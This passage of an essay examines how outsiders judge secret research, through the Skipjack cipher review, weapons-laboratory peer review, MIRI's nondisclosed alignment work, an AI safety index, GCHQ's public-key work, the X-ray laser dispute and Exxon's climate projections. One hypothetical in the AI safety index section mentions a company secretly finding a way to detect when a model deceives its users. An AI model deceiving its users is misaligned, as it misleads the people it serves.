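A correct verdict also does not show that the panel added much to what the NSA already knew. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of ciphers from the NSA's process are good, meaning that they have no shortcut, and that a panel always approves those. If the panel would catch only 20 percent of bad ciphers in five weeks, its approval raises the chance that a cipher is good from 90 to about 92 percent. If it would catch 80 percent, its approval raises that chance to about 98 percent. The public therefore needed to know how likely the panel was to find a flaw, as well as whether it had found one.

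Public analysis had errors too. A second group reported attacks on versions with up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 another cryptographer, Louis Granboulan, found a problem in some of those attacks. He could find it because both the cipher and the attacks were public. If the 1993 panel had made a similar mistake, only someone with access to Skipjack could have noticed.

### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

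A rival laboratory can spend years on a problem, compared with the Skipjack panel's weeks, and has its own equipment. Two American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear explosive part of warheads. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that after the country stopped test explosions in 1992, the two laboratories had to rely on computer simulations, smaller experiments and each other.

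The two laboratories use different computer programs and different models of the physics. For instance, they worked out plutonium's equation of state, which relates its pressure, density and temperature, in fundamentally different ways. Both laboratories trust a warhead simulation more when their results agree despite these differences, and a disagreement means that at least one is wrong. A detailed comparison of how well each approach to plutonium fitted the data settled some long-standing disagreements.

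The formal version of this check began in 2008. Each year, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore must write a letter on the condition of the weapons their laboratories are responsible for. Each director can ask a team at the other laboratory to examine specific questions about a weapon. The team builds its own model of the weapon, runs its own programs and reports straight to the director who asked. That director also gets a reply from the weapon's designers. Since 2003 the law has also required red teams, with members from the two design laboratories and Sandia, to challenge the designers' assumptions.

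An earlier scheme went further by having two teams separately review the entire design and test history of the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, in 1996 and 1997. The laboratories then replaced this with smaller reviews that they considered less cumbersome. That is understandable, since each laboratory already takes part in about 800 reviews a year, but smaller reviews probably miss more.

The 2015 report gave several examples of problems that reviewers had found and argued that test explosions would have revealed few, if any, of them. An explosion shows whether one warhead worked on one day, but it does not easily show why, or whether others of the same design will work after another twenty years in storage.

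Rival laboratories are most useful if they make different mistakes. If each has a 10 percent chance of giving a wrong answer about an aging warhead, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1 percent of the time, and their answers may differ enough to raise suspicion. If half of each laboratory's risk instead comes from shared plutonium data, both will be wrong slightly more than 5 percent of the time, usually with the same answer.

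The 2015 committee heard concerns that this was starting to happen. Staff were moving between the laboratories, and the government was encouraging the laboratories to share programs and methods. Sharing saves money and spreads good ideas, so the laboratories can't sensibly ban it. The committee recommended that directors watch who sits on review panels. That recommendation seems too weak, because two reviewers from different laboratories can still run the same program. Directors who want an independent answer should also ask which data and programs the two teams share.

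### Competing designs

In a review, a second team looks for faults in somebody else's design. In a design competition, two teams each produce a design for the same purpose, and the customer chooses one. Competition costs more, but it can show whether a better design was possible. For example, a reviewer may confirm that a coating lasts 1,000 hours, but finding out whether a coating could last 2,000 hours requires a second team that tries to make a better one.

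By 2015 the United States had not held a full competition for a new nuclear weapon for more than twenty years. The laboratories had come close with the Reliable Replacement Warhead, for which a team led by Livermore and another led by Los Alamos each produced a design. Each team then criticized the other's design at a large meeting in front of officials from the Pentagon and the weapons agency.

The criticism improved both designs. It also left the two laboratories with bad feeling and a distrust of the agency that the committee said persisted in 2015. Congress then canceled the program before either team had built a prototype, so nobody learned whether a factory could make the designs. The committee considered this a serious loss, because designers who never test their designs in practice do not fully exercise their skills.

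The annual reviews avoid the ill feeling because no money depends on them and neither laboratory wins or loses. Several current and former directors thought this was a key to the reviews' success. Teams that have nothing to lose will share their methods more freely, but a team that wants to win a contract has a strong reason to search for its rival's mistakes, and may exaggerate them. It is reasonable to use friendly reviews for routine checks and save competition for new designs, preferably with prototypes and a smaller audience for early criticism.

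### Work without a rival

Sandia has no American counterpart with the same range of expertise. It makes up for this partly by testing its components, which it can shake, heat, and fly in a missile with a dummy warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore can't test theirs by exploding them. Sandia also has an internal team that assesses the safety, security and reliability of its weapons and reports directly to the laboratory's director. The members are Sandia experts on assignments of up to three years, after which they presumably return to work with the people whose work they assessed.

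Reviewers who have not worked on weapons can catch errors and suggest methods that weapons specialists miss. Sandia designed a signal for a safety system in the part of a warhead that arms and fires it, and its staff missed a mathematical error in the design during several in-house reviews. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the US Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no experience with weapons suggested a way to study it, and both laboratories adopted the method.

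The laboratories chose these examples for the committee, so the examples cannot show how often outsiders help. They do suggest that a reviewer does not always need the same specialty as the researcher. A laboratory that can't find a second specialist in warhead safety signals, for example, could ask a mathematician to review the work. In 2014 the committee learned that reviews of Sandia's components only occasionally included outside technical experts. New Sandia guidance that same month called for broad outside participation.

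Reviewers are scarce even for work that has a rival. Peck (2026), in *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is ‘deteriorating,’ study finds*, reports that a backlog of security clearances has hampered Pentagon research, and the backlog presumably delays new reviewers too. One remedy is to use people who have already worked with the secrets. Retired weapons designers and officers review the stockpile every year for the military command responsible for nuclear weapons, and the 2015 committee included a retired member of Los Alamos. Such people need little explanation, but they learned the subject in the organizations they are judging and may share their blind spots. A panel could combine one or two of them with scientists from neighboring fields, who are more likely to ask why everyone makes a particular assumption.

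Even a good reviewer can't make anyone act on a recommendation. The committee heard of cases in which the Air Force or Navy did not make changes that reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In another case, the team responsible for a component did not fully fix a problem because the review hadn't been rigorous enough to persuade it to spend the money.

### What reviewers cannot see or show

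A compartment can hide a fact that a reviewer needs. A panel might approve the drone coating after excellent furnace tests without knowing that the drone will fly from ships and that a record in another compartment shows the coating cracking in sea air.

The Skipjack panel had a partial remedy for this. Stephen Kent, one of its five members, already knew some of the NSA's secret ciphers for protecting classified information, and he visited the agency to compare Skipjack with them. A reviewer who already has access to a related compartment can notice if something is missing. Brickell and colleagues wrote that the NSA's staff had been forthcoming with everything the panel requested, but the panel could judge this only for material it knew to request. Organizations could also have one official with access to every relevant compartment read a panel's draft and say whether anything the panel hadn't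 seen would change its conclusions. The panel would have to trust that official, but it would no longer depend on guessing what to ask for.

Finally, the public usually can't check cleared reviewers' conclusions. It has even less information if the review is secret, as at Livermore, or if an agency stops publishing. In August 2026 the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons testing reports while cutting its independent testing office, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, but critics warn of costly mistakes.

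The Skipjack report shows how much reviewers can disclose without revealing the secret. It named the reviewers and their employers, listed the tests, and stated how far the panel had relied on the NSA. Anyone could check the 36-year estimate with a calculator, but outsiders could not check the claim about differential cryptanalysis until 1998. Still, a careful reader in 1993 could see that the claim rested on five weeks' work and give it less weight than the arithmetic.

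## Judging secret work by open publications and reputation

Most people who need an opinion on confidential research, such as donors or students choosing an employer, have to judge a group by its publications and its reputation among other scientists, because they will never sit on a cleared board or work in a rival laboratory. They usually reason that because the group's open work is good and the same people use the same methods in secret, the secret work is probably good too.

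### From the open paper to the secret file

Suppose the ceramists at the weapons laboratory have published an excellent paper on how oxygen attacks ceramics. The paper shows that they understand oxidation. It is weaker evidence that the drone's coating works, because other people at the laboratory may have made the coating. Even if the same ceramists made it, the hard part may have been bonding the ceramic to metal, which the paper doesn't cover. They may also have been less careful with the coating than with the paper, knowing that no outsider would try to reproduce it.

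A strong open record should raise expectations of a group's secret work, but not to the same level. Suppose groups' scores for open and secret work follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. A group whose open work is two standard deviations above average beats about 98 percent of groups. Its secret work would, on average, be only one standard deviation above the mean, which beats about 84 percent. There would still be about a one-in-eight chance that its secret work is below average. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it would require access to the secret work.

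Some scientists want closer links between classified and open research. At the 2005 workshop described by the National Research Council, Jill Trewhella argued that researchers in classified fields must also be allowed to compete and face peer review in open ones, so that other scientists could vet their basic ideas and approaches before anyone used them in secret. She added that open research makes a career in a weapons laboratory more attractive. David Mao of the Carnegie Institute of Washington gave the example of high-pressure physics, where university scientists take no direct part in classified work but their theoretical knowledge has helped guide defense programs.

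This arrangement can catch errors as well as reveal talent. Open review could expose the ceramists' faulty temperature sensor if they also used it for an open paper, but not if they used it only in the secret furnace. Trewhella called for effective review of secret work too, so she evidently did not think open review was enough. The arrangement also depends on contact with outsiders, which security rules restrict. Miriam John of Sandia reported a strong perception that the weapons laboratories' collaborations with universities, industry and foreign scientists had "dramatically declined", although Sandia had worked hard to keep its visitor programs going.

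A drug company could promote chemists partly for their papers, provided that good papers and good drugs tend to come from the same work.

### Nine papers from twenty studies

An organization's published work can give a misleading picture of its secret work even if the same people do both with equal care, because outsiders see only what the organization releases. Suppose a company runs 20 internal studies, of which 8 succeed, and publishes 6 of the successes and 3 of the failures. Two thirds of its published studies succeeded, compared with 40% of all its studies.

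| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Published | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Unpublished | 2 | 9 | 18% |

Outsiders see only the 9 published studies, 6 of which succeeded, and will probably think the company much better than it is. Anyone who judges the secret work by those studies will be even further off, because only 2 of the 11 unpublished studies succeeded.

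The bias can also run the other way, because a company that fears its competitors may publish its failures and keep its successes secret. If it publishes 2 of its 8 successes and 9 of its 12 failures, outsiders see 2 successes in 11 studies, while 6 of the 9 hidden studies succeeded. Outsiders therefore need to know why a company withholds research before they draw conclusions from what it publishes.

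The correction is simple if somebody knows how selectively the company publishes. If a success is *r* times as likely to be published as a failure, the true odds of success are the published odds divided by *r*. In the table, the published odds are 2 to 1 and *r* is 3, so the true odds are 2 to 3, a 40 percent success rate. But if *r* could be anything from one third to 3, the true success rate behind the same nine papers could be anywhere from 40 to 86 percent.

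The company could announce that it ran 20 studies, which would narrow the range without revealing any results. The true rate would then lie between 30 percent, if all 11 hidden studies failed, and 85 percent, if they all succeeded. That range is still wide, but it no longer depends on a guess about the company's motives.

### An institute that stopped publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does alignment research, the part of AI safety concerned with the goals and behavior of AI systems. It published its research for years, then began keeping most of it secret, and later announced how its main secret project had gone. Outsiders could then compare their earlier guesses about the project with its outcome, which few other groups have made possible.

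Even MIRI's open papers were hard to judge. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had four internal advisers and eight outsiders review some of them anonymously, according to a reply by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016). Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about the research. It relied partly on reputation, because it believed MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in great detail.

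A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It explained that a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. The foundation was still skeptical because of its other advisers' arguments, and claimed only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable.

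In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Soares (2018) explained in *2018 update our new research directions* that most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The new research involved building software to test ideas for making AI systems understandable from the start. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that most modern AI systems use to learn.

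Soares gave several reasons for MIRI's secrecy. MIRI was in a hurry, and writing for outsiders took time. He thought the ideas were still too confused to be much use to anyone else, and compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in private, when they didn't have to wonder whether each new idea was safe to share.

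MIRI's remaining reason for keeping its work private was that alignment research might help people build more powerful AI before anyone could control it. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them faster, so a similar safety idea could be published widely. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own ideas would resemble.

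Fear of helping others build dangerous AI is a reason to hide good results, but wanting to save time on exposition is a reason to hide all results, including those a critic would quickly find fault with. Soares expected MIRI to get less scientific feedback under the policy, and admitted that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

### How donors judged it

Open Philanthropy committed about $10.4 million to MIRI after the secrecy policy, compared with $4.25 million before it. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, including a later addition, and in 2020 the foundation recommended another $7.7 million. Neither write-up cites a new technical review. In both, the foundation says it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, when it could read the papers. MIRI (2019) also announced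 $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

A committee of foundation staff and trusted outside advisers set the size of both Open Philanthropy grants. Members read and discussed material submitted by the grantees, then each voted on how to divide a fixed budget, and the foundation averaged the votes. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* acknowledges that the foundation thought it was giving these groups less oversight than it ideally would, and that it believed individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. A small donor reassured by the large grants was therefore relying mostly on the foundation's earlier opinion of the groups.

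One independent reviewer, who compared AI safety groups every year to help donors choose, stopped donating to MIRI in 2018 after many years of giving. The reviewer accepted that dangerous ideas might need to stay secret, and didn't want to punish a group for being careful. But a group might also be silent because it had produced nothing worth publishing, because it enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets, or because it was doing something wrong. Donors could not tell which reason applied. The reviewer suggested that large donors might read the secret work and vouch for it to small donors, but knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

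Others thought this too strict. One reader answered that hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was open, so secrecy had removed little scrutiny. The readers may have been few, but a single outside reader of an open paper had led Open Philanthropy to give $3.75 million. Another reader argued that donors can fairly judge a group by its public output alone and treat the rest as overhead. This rule is sensible if the public output would be worth the whole budget, and it doesn't require donors to judge the secret work.

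### What MIRI reported in 2020

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced in December that the secret project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project. MIRI wrote in early 2024 that it had then spent several years reorienting.

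MIRI's open work had meanwhile gone reasonably well. In the same year its researchers published two new mathematical frameworks that MIRI considered interesting, and a revised paper of theirs appeared in a logic journal. Anyone who judged the secret project by these publications would have been misled, and MIRI had warned against doing so. Its 2019 appeal to donors described selected public work without implying that it was representative, and a year later MIRI called such work "unrepresentative".

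Soares had been more encouraging in 2018, when he wrote that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new research either. The problems were similar, but logical induction was mathematics, while the new project depended on writing software and grew out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. The positive review in 2017 was good evidence that MIRI could produce a strong theorem, but poor evidence that it could replace gradient descent.

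The failure does not prove that the donors who stayed were wrong. If they gave the research a 10 percent chance of being extremely valuable, they already thought it would probably fail.

Full access might not have kept outside evaluators from misjudging MIRI's new research. In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI, where people knew the work best, expected it "to die soon". He also conceded that its value rested mainly on abstract arguments, with little yet to demonstrate, so a visiting expert could have spent a week with the code and come away just as hopeful.

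The best warning outsiders received was MIRI's statement in December 2019 that it was making "steady progress" but was disappointed with its concrete results. The independent reviewer gave the statement little weight, because groups differ more in how confidently they talk than in how much they achieve. That is a good reason to discount boasts, but a group that depends on donations has much less reason to exaggerate its disappointments than its successes, so donors should have taken the admission more seriously.

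### Grading AI companies from public material

MIRI at least volunteered bad news to its donors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to replace impressions of the large AI companies with a regular procedure. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The index's fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

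The institute's staff collected company reports, research papers, test results and press investigations up to June 3. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0, and then averaged the six area scores. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral lowest with 0.33, an F. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

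Safety research makes up only a small part of the overall grade. One of the four indicators in its area tracks whether companies publish research relevant to extreme risks. If the experts weighted all four equally, this indicator would make up one twenty-fourth of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on it would then gain about 0.17 points, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

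Unpublished research barely affects the Future of Life Institute's grades. Two companies with identical publications would receive the same grade even if one had secretly found a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users and the other had secretly found that its own method doesn't work. The Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are true.

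The grades also reward openness directly. One of the six areas is information sharing, where the top three companies all received their best marks, and returning the institute's survey is one of the indicators. The five companies that returned it took the top five places. If the survey and the ranking were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 126 times. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the experts more to praise. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87, so the survey alone could easily account for their order.

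For judging secret research, the marks for governance are probably more useful than the overall grade. Continued silence from staff is slightly reassuring at a company that protects whistleblowers, because its hidden failures are more likely to be exposed, but silence means very little at a company that punishes critics. The marks still describe the conditions in which people do the research, not whether it is sound.

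### When to rely on reputation

The best argument for relying on reputation is that it draws on more evidence than any outsider could read. A respected group has usually done careful work on many projects over many years, and its former colleagues remember how it treated awkward results that never reached a journal. Such a reputation is hard to fake, and the group risks damaging it if its secret work later turns out to be bad. People who trusted the NSA's skill with ciphers in 1993 were right about Skipjack without needing a clearance.

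A good reputation is informative but can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 30 percent of groups do good secret work, and those groups are three times as likely as the others to be well regarded. A good reputation then raises the chance that a group's secret work is good from 30 to 56 percent. That is a sound reason to meet the group before meeting its competitors, or to give it a small grant, but it would be reckless to put the coating on every drone in the fleet on that basis.

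A group's reputation often misleads when the group moves to a different kind of problem. The NSA had a strong reputation for ciphers, for example, but the Clipper chip's mechanism for police access was flawed. Reputation also goes out of date when the people who earned it leave, and secrecy can hide their departure from everyone except their colleagues.

Evaluators can also easily count the same opinion several times. If a reviewer admires a research group, one foundation trusts the reviewer, and five smaller donors trust the foundation, the group seems to have seven admirers, although only the reviewer has read its work. A new donor can guard against this by asking each admirer what they have read and when.

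The wish to protect a reputation makes researchers careful only if they expect someone to find out what they did. MIRI's staff knew that they would eventually have to tell their donors something, but a weapons designer whose files have no release date can be wrong for a whole career without damaging an excellent reputation.

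## What later disclosure shows about earlier judgments

Some secret files eventually become public because governments declassify them, courts make companies hand them over, or journalists or unhappy employees get hold of them. Anyone can then compare what evaluators concluded with what happened afterward, as cryptographers did with the Skipjack panel's verdict after 1998. The comparison is informative only if the file contains a judgment clear enough to be proved wrong and later events have tested it.

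### An invention that GCHQ put aside

In the 1960s the British armed forces were encrypting more and more messages. Each sender and receiver needed a copy of the same secret key, and delivering the keys safely was slow and expensive. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that in 1969 the military asked James Ellis, a cryptographer at Britain's codemaking and codebreaking agency, GCHQ, to look for a better way.

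Ellis asked whether a sender and receiver had to share a key at all. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, explains the answer with padlocks. Bob makes hundreds of identical padlocks, leaves them at post offices and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and snaps one of Bob's padlocks shut. Anyone can lock a box this way, but only Bob can open it, and he never has to send anyone his key. Ellis proved that a mathematical version was possible by describing one made of look-up tables, but nobody could build the tables because some would have needed at least 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

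GCHQ's chief mathematician reviewed the idea of public key cryptography in 1969. According to Cocks (2008), *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, he saw no objection in principle but couldn't think of a way to make it work. Mathematicians and engineers studied the problem for another three years without solving it. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, who had joined GCHQ about six weeks earlier, solved it in half an hour.

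In Cocks's method, the receiver picks two prime numbers, say 5 and 7, and announces their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and transmits the remainder, 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out which powers of 18 will recover the original number. 18⁵ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 18³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both is 2. An eavesdropper sees 35 and 18 but not the primes. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) estimated that finding them would take a number of steps that grows with the fourth root of the product, or about 10²⁰ steps for an 80-digit product.

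Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson spent five hours looking for a mistake in this method and instead came up with a different method. He later found a simpler version. American academics soon made the same discoveries independently. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's simpler method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a close relative of Cocks's, now called RSA, in 1977. These methods later made it possible to shop and bank securely online.

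GCHQ didn't use either method at the time. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says that the agency seriously considered it and decided, "quite correctly at the time", that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and still been slow, and the aim was to save money. Authentication was also a concern, since an enemy could hand out public keys in someone else's name.

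In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) guessed that a minicomputer would take about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key, enough to encrypt only 200 characters at eight bits each. He was more optimistic than Cocks about the technology, because he thought special hardware could reach the speed of a telegraph. But he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that the method was secure.

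GCHQ's decision not to build the system in 1974 seems reasonable. Cocks is defending his former employer, but private companies could use the published methods from 1977, and by his account their first products appeared only around 1985. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ never understood what it had. An army sends keys down a chain of command, so it has little need to exchange secrets with strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do so constantly. Schneier also claims that the British did not see the idea as a way to manage keys, which is hard to believe because Cocks opens his 1973 note by saying that the method requires no shared key lists.

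GCHQ's later decisions are harder to defend. Its managers had ruled out a patent, partly because they would have had to publish the method. When Diffie and Hellman applied for one in 1976, Williamson wanted GCHQ to go public and block the application, but his managers refused. According to Singh, they were starting to regret this by the early 1980s. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. GCHQ's managers, like those at Xerox, had judged an invention by its use to their own organization. Their judgment was right in 1974, but they did not reconsider it soon enough as computers improved.

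GCHQ disclosed the work in December 1997. The public lost little from the secrecy, because outsiders matched Cocks's work within about four years, but it also gained almost nothing from GCHQ having done it first. Ellis, who died a month before the announcement, had once told Diffie that "you people did much more with it than we did."

### The X-ray laser at Livermore

GCHQ was slow to see the value of a good idea. In the early 1980s some scientists at Livermore made the opposite mistake, promising too much for an unproven laser that would use a nuclear explosion to produce beams of X-rays. The laser became part of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which was meant to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Livermore tested it underground, where each explosion left the scientists only a moment to take measurements.

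To destroy missiles, the laser would have to concentrate a great deal of power in a narrow beam. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that the pulse was so intense that it interacted with the device measuring its power, and that the power figures from past tests were inaccurate. Livermore's scientists found signs of the problem in their own data and changed some of the equipment. They presented results to officials of the missile defense program in June 1985 and had to return with revised figures in July. The dispute was about how much laser light the device had produced, since none of the critics named in the press doubted that it had produced some.

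By then the laboratory's most famous physicist, Edward Teller, had been writing to senior officials. In December 1983 he told the president's science adviser that three measured properties of the laser were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he described a more advanced design, Super-Excalibur, to the chief arms control negotiator, Paul Nitze. He wrote that a single laser module the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was then mainly a theory. In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood gave CIA director William Casey an energy figure that was based on the uncorrected measurements.

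Roy Woodruff, who headed Livermore's weapons research, thought these claims too optimistic. He drafted a letter to the science adviser saying that the laser was not ready for engineering, and one to Nitze saying that a weapon like the one Teller described was "Not impossible, but very unlikely." The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them, and he didn't. Batzel argued that the science adviser was a physicist who knew Teller was a "technical optimist", and objected that the letter to Nitze asked for money outside the normal channels. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. Two years later a group opposed to the missile defense program made the dispute public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

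A congressman asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to investigate. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) did not uphold much of Woodruff's complaint. The laboratory's official presentations, including Woodruff's own, had made claims similar to most of those he objected to. In January 1984 he had told the science adviser that two of the three properties were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, wording at least as strong as Teller's. Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate. Batzel had not silenced Woodruff completely, as Woodruff had briefed Nitze in person for about two hours.

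But GAO judged Teller's and Wood's statements against the laboratory's official ones, without checking whether anyone's claims were correct. This method could show that Teller was not alone in his claims, but it could not detect a mistake that the whole laboratory shared. GAO also did not look in the official records for anything like the claim about the desk-sized weapon. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported that claim, although he later added that none refuted it. According to The Scientist (1989), a congressman demanded that GAO retract its report, and GAO refused.

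The Energy Department had already commissioned two investigations of its own, which found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as personal ones. One of the investigators, John Foster, was a former director of Livermore. He reported that the officials concerned did not feel misled. This is weak evidence, because people who have been misled usually don't know it.

The United States never deployed an X-ray laser, so Teller's letters look like a case of overrating research. It is less clear whether the government was wrong to fund the work. The Energy Department argued that it had to do the research to find out whether the Soviet Union could build such a laser, and even a disappointing answer was useful for that purpose. Galison's belief that open review would have demolished the project's assumptions is also hard to test. Reviewers with access did find technical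 problems, but GAO found that most of those reviewers still supported the program.

The measurement error is more instructive because it shows that a laboratory can correct its own files quickly and still leave an important official with the wrong number. People with access to the secret research found the error, and the missile defense officials received corrected figures about a month after the wrong ones. But Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey, who had heard the original claim.

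### Exxon's climate projections

At Livermore, the optimistic claims went out before the data. From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon studied how much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would warm the planet. They briefed managers on their results and published some of them. Their research was good, but the company's leaders publicly disparaged this kind of research. In 2015 journalists uncovered internal company documents on the subject, and cities and states later sued the company.

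For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications for graphs or tables of future temperatures. They found 16 projections from 1977 to 2003, half of them in internal documents. Exxon's scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, mostly with academic partners, and took the other 4 from outside sources.

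The study digitized the old graphs and compared each projection with measured temperatures from its publication until 2019, or until the projection ended. It counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the difference between the two warming rates could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both. Ten of the 16 passed. The study also compared how much warming each model predicted for a given change in the heat trapped by greenhouse gases, so that a wrong guess about future emissions would not count against the climate model. Twelve of the 16 passed this second test. If related scenarios from the same graph count as one projection, 10 of 12 pass the first test and 9 of 12 pass the second. These counts give the study's headline range of 63 to 83 percent.

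A projection with wide error bars can pass such a test easily, much as a vague Star Gate report could satisfy its reader. The study therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's typical error with that of a forecast of no warming. If temperatures rise by 0.18 °C per decade, a forecast of no warming is off by 0.18 °C and a projection of 0.24 °C is off by 0.06 °C. The projection's error is a third as large, so it scores about 67 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one less accurate than the no-warming forecast scores below zero.

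| Projections | Average warming per decade (°C) | Skill over time (%) | Skill adjusted for emissions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 that Exxon's scientists reported | 0.20 | 67 | 67 |
| The 12 from models Exxon's scientists built or ran | – | 72 | 75 |
| 18 academic and government projections | 0.19 | 69 | 69 |
| Three that NASA's James Hansen gave Congress in 1988 | – | 38–66 | 28–81 |

The individual scores also make it possible to compare a company's internal research with its published research, which is rare. The 8 internal projections have an average skill over time of about 60 percent, against 74 percent for the 8 published ones. Most of the gap comes from one graph, borrowed from elsewhere by an Exxon scientist in 1977, that predicted far too much warming. Without it, the internal average is 71 percent. An outsider who had judged Exxon's internal climate work by its published papers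 would have been about right.

These are good results, but the 16 projections are not fully independent. Seven came from a single model, and the study checked all of them against the same few decades of weather. Two of the study's authors have also given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against them. They disclosed this, and anyone can repeat their calculations from public documents.

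Exxon's leaders publicly dismissed this kind of work. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models" or "sheer speculation". At the time, nobody could yet have compared the projections with several decades of warming. But Exxon's own scientists had given error ranges that excluded zero human-caused warming, and Supran and colleagues found no internal projection that contradicted them.

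According to Scientific American, Exxon spokesperson Todd Spitler replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers public. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* mentions that Exxon also won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change. Spitler is correct about the papers, and they weaken any claim that Exxon hid all its climate science. But if Exxon's scientists kept pace with the field, their projections deserved about as much trust as other scientists' projections, as the study also found. Spitler's reply doesn't explain why the company's leaders spoke as if the projections were worthless.

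Exxon's failure came after the research, when the company described the state of the science to outsiders. Its scientists had not pursued a bad idea or dropped a good one. People who judge confidential research by what a company's leaders say usually worry about boasting, but a company can also have reasons to make good research sound weak.

### Why the cases give no error rate

Such cases are a poor guide to how often secret organizations misjudge research, because files aren't opened at random. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that agencies normally reveal cryptographic secrets only once secrecy clearly brings no further benefit. GCHQ disclosed its invention after the rest of the world had made it famous. The X-ray laser dispute became public because a senior scientist had resigned and opponents of the program wanted to use the story. Journalists investigated Exxon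 because climate change had become important. People have less reason to leak or seek out the file of a dull project that managers judged correctly.

The distortion can be very large. Suppose an agency shelves 100 ideas, of which 10 were good. Outsiders rediscover many of the good ones, and the agency eventually discloses 5 of them to claim credit. It also discloses 2 of the 90 bad ones. Historians will then find that 5 of the 7 known decisions (71 percent) were mistakes, when the true figure is 10 percent. As with selectively published studies, nobody can correct for this without knowing how likely each kind of file is to be disclosed.

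Released records are also incomplete. GCHQ released several technical papers, but not the memos in which its managers discussed Ellis's idea. A former colleague, Richard Walton, paraphrased the memos for Singh while holding up the lid of his briefcase so that Singh couldn't read them. In its unclassified report on the X-ray laser, GAO replaced the dates in Teller's forecasts with phrases such as "[in the foreseeable future]", so outsiders can't calculate how wrong he was. The Exxon study could use only the internal documents that had become public. Missing documents are a smaller worry there, because Exxon would have had a strong reason to release any internal projection of little or no warming.

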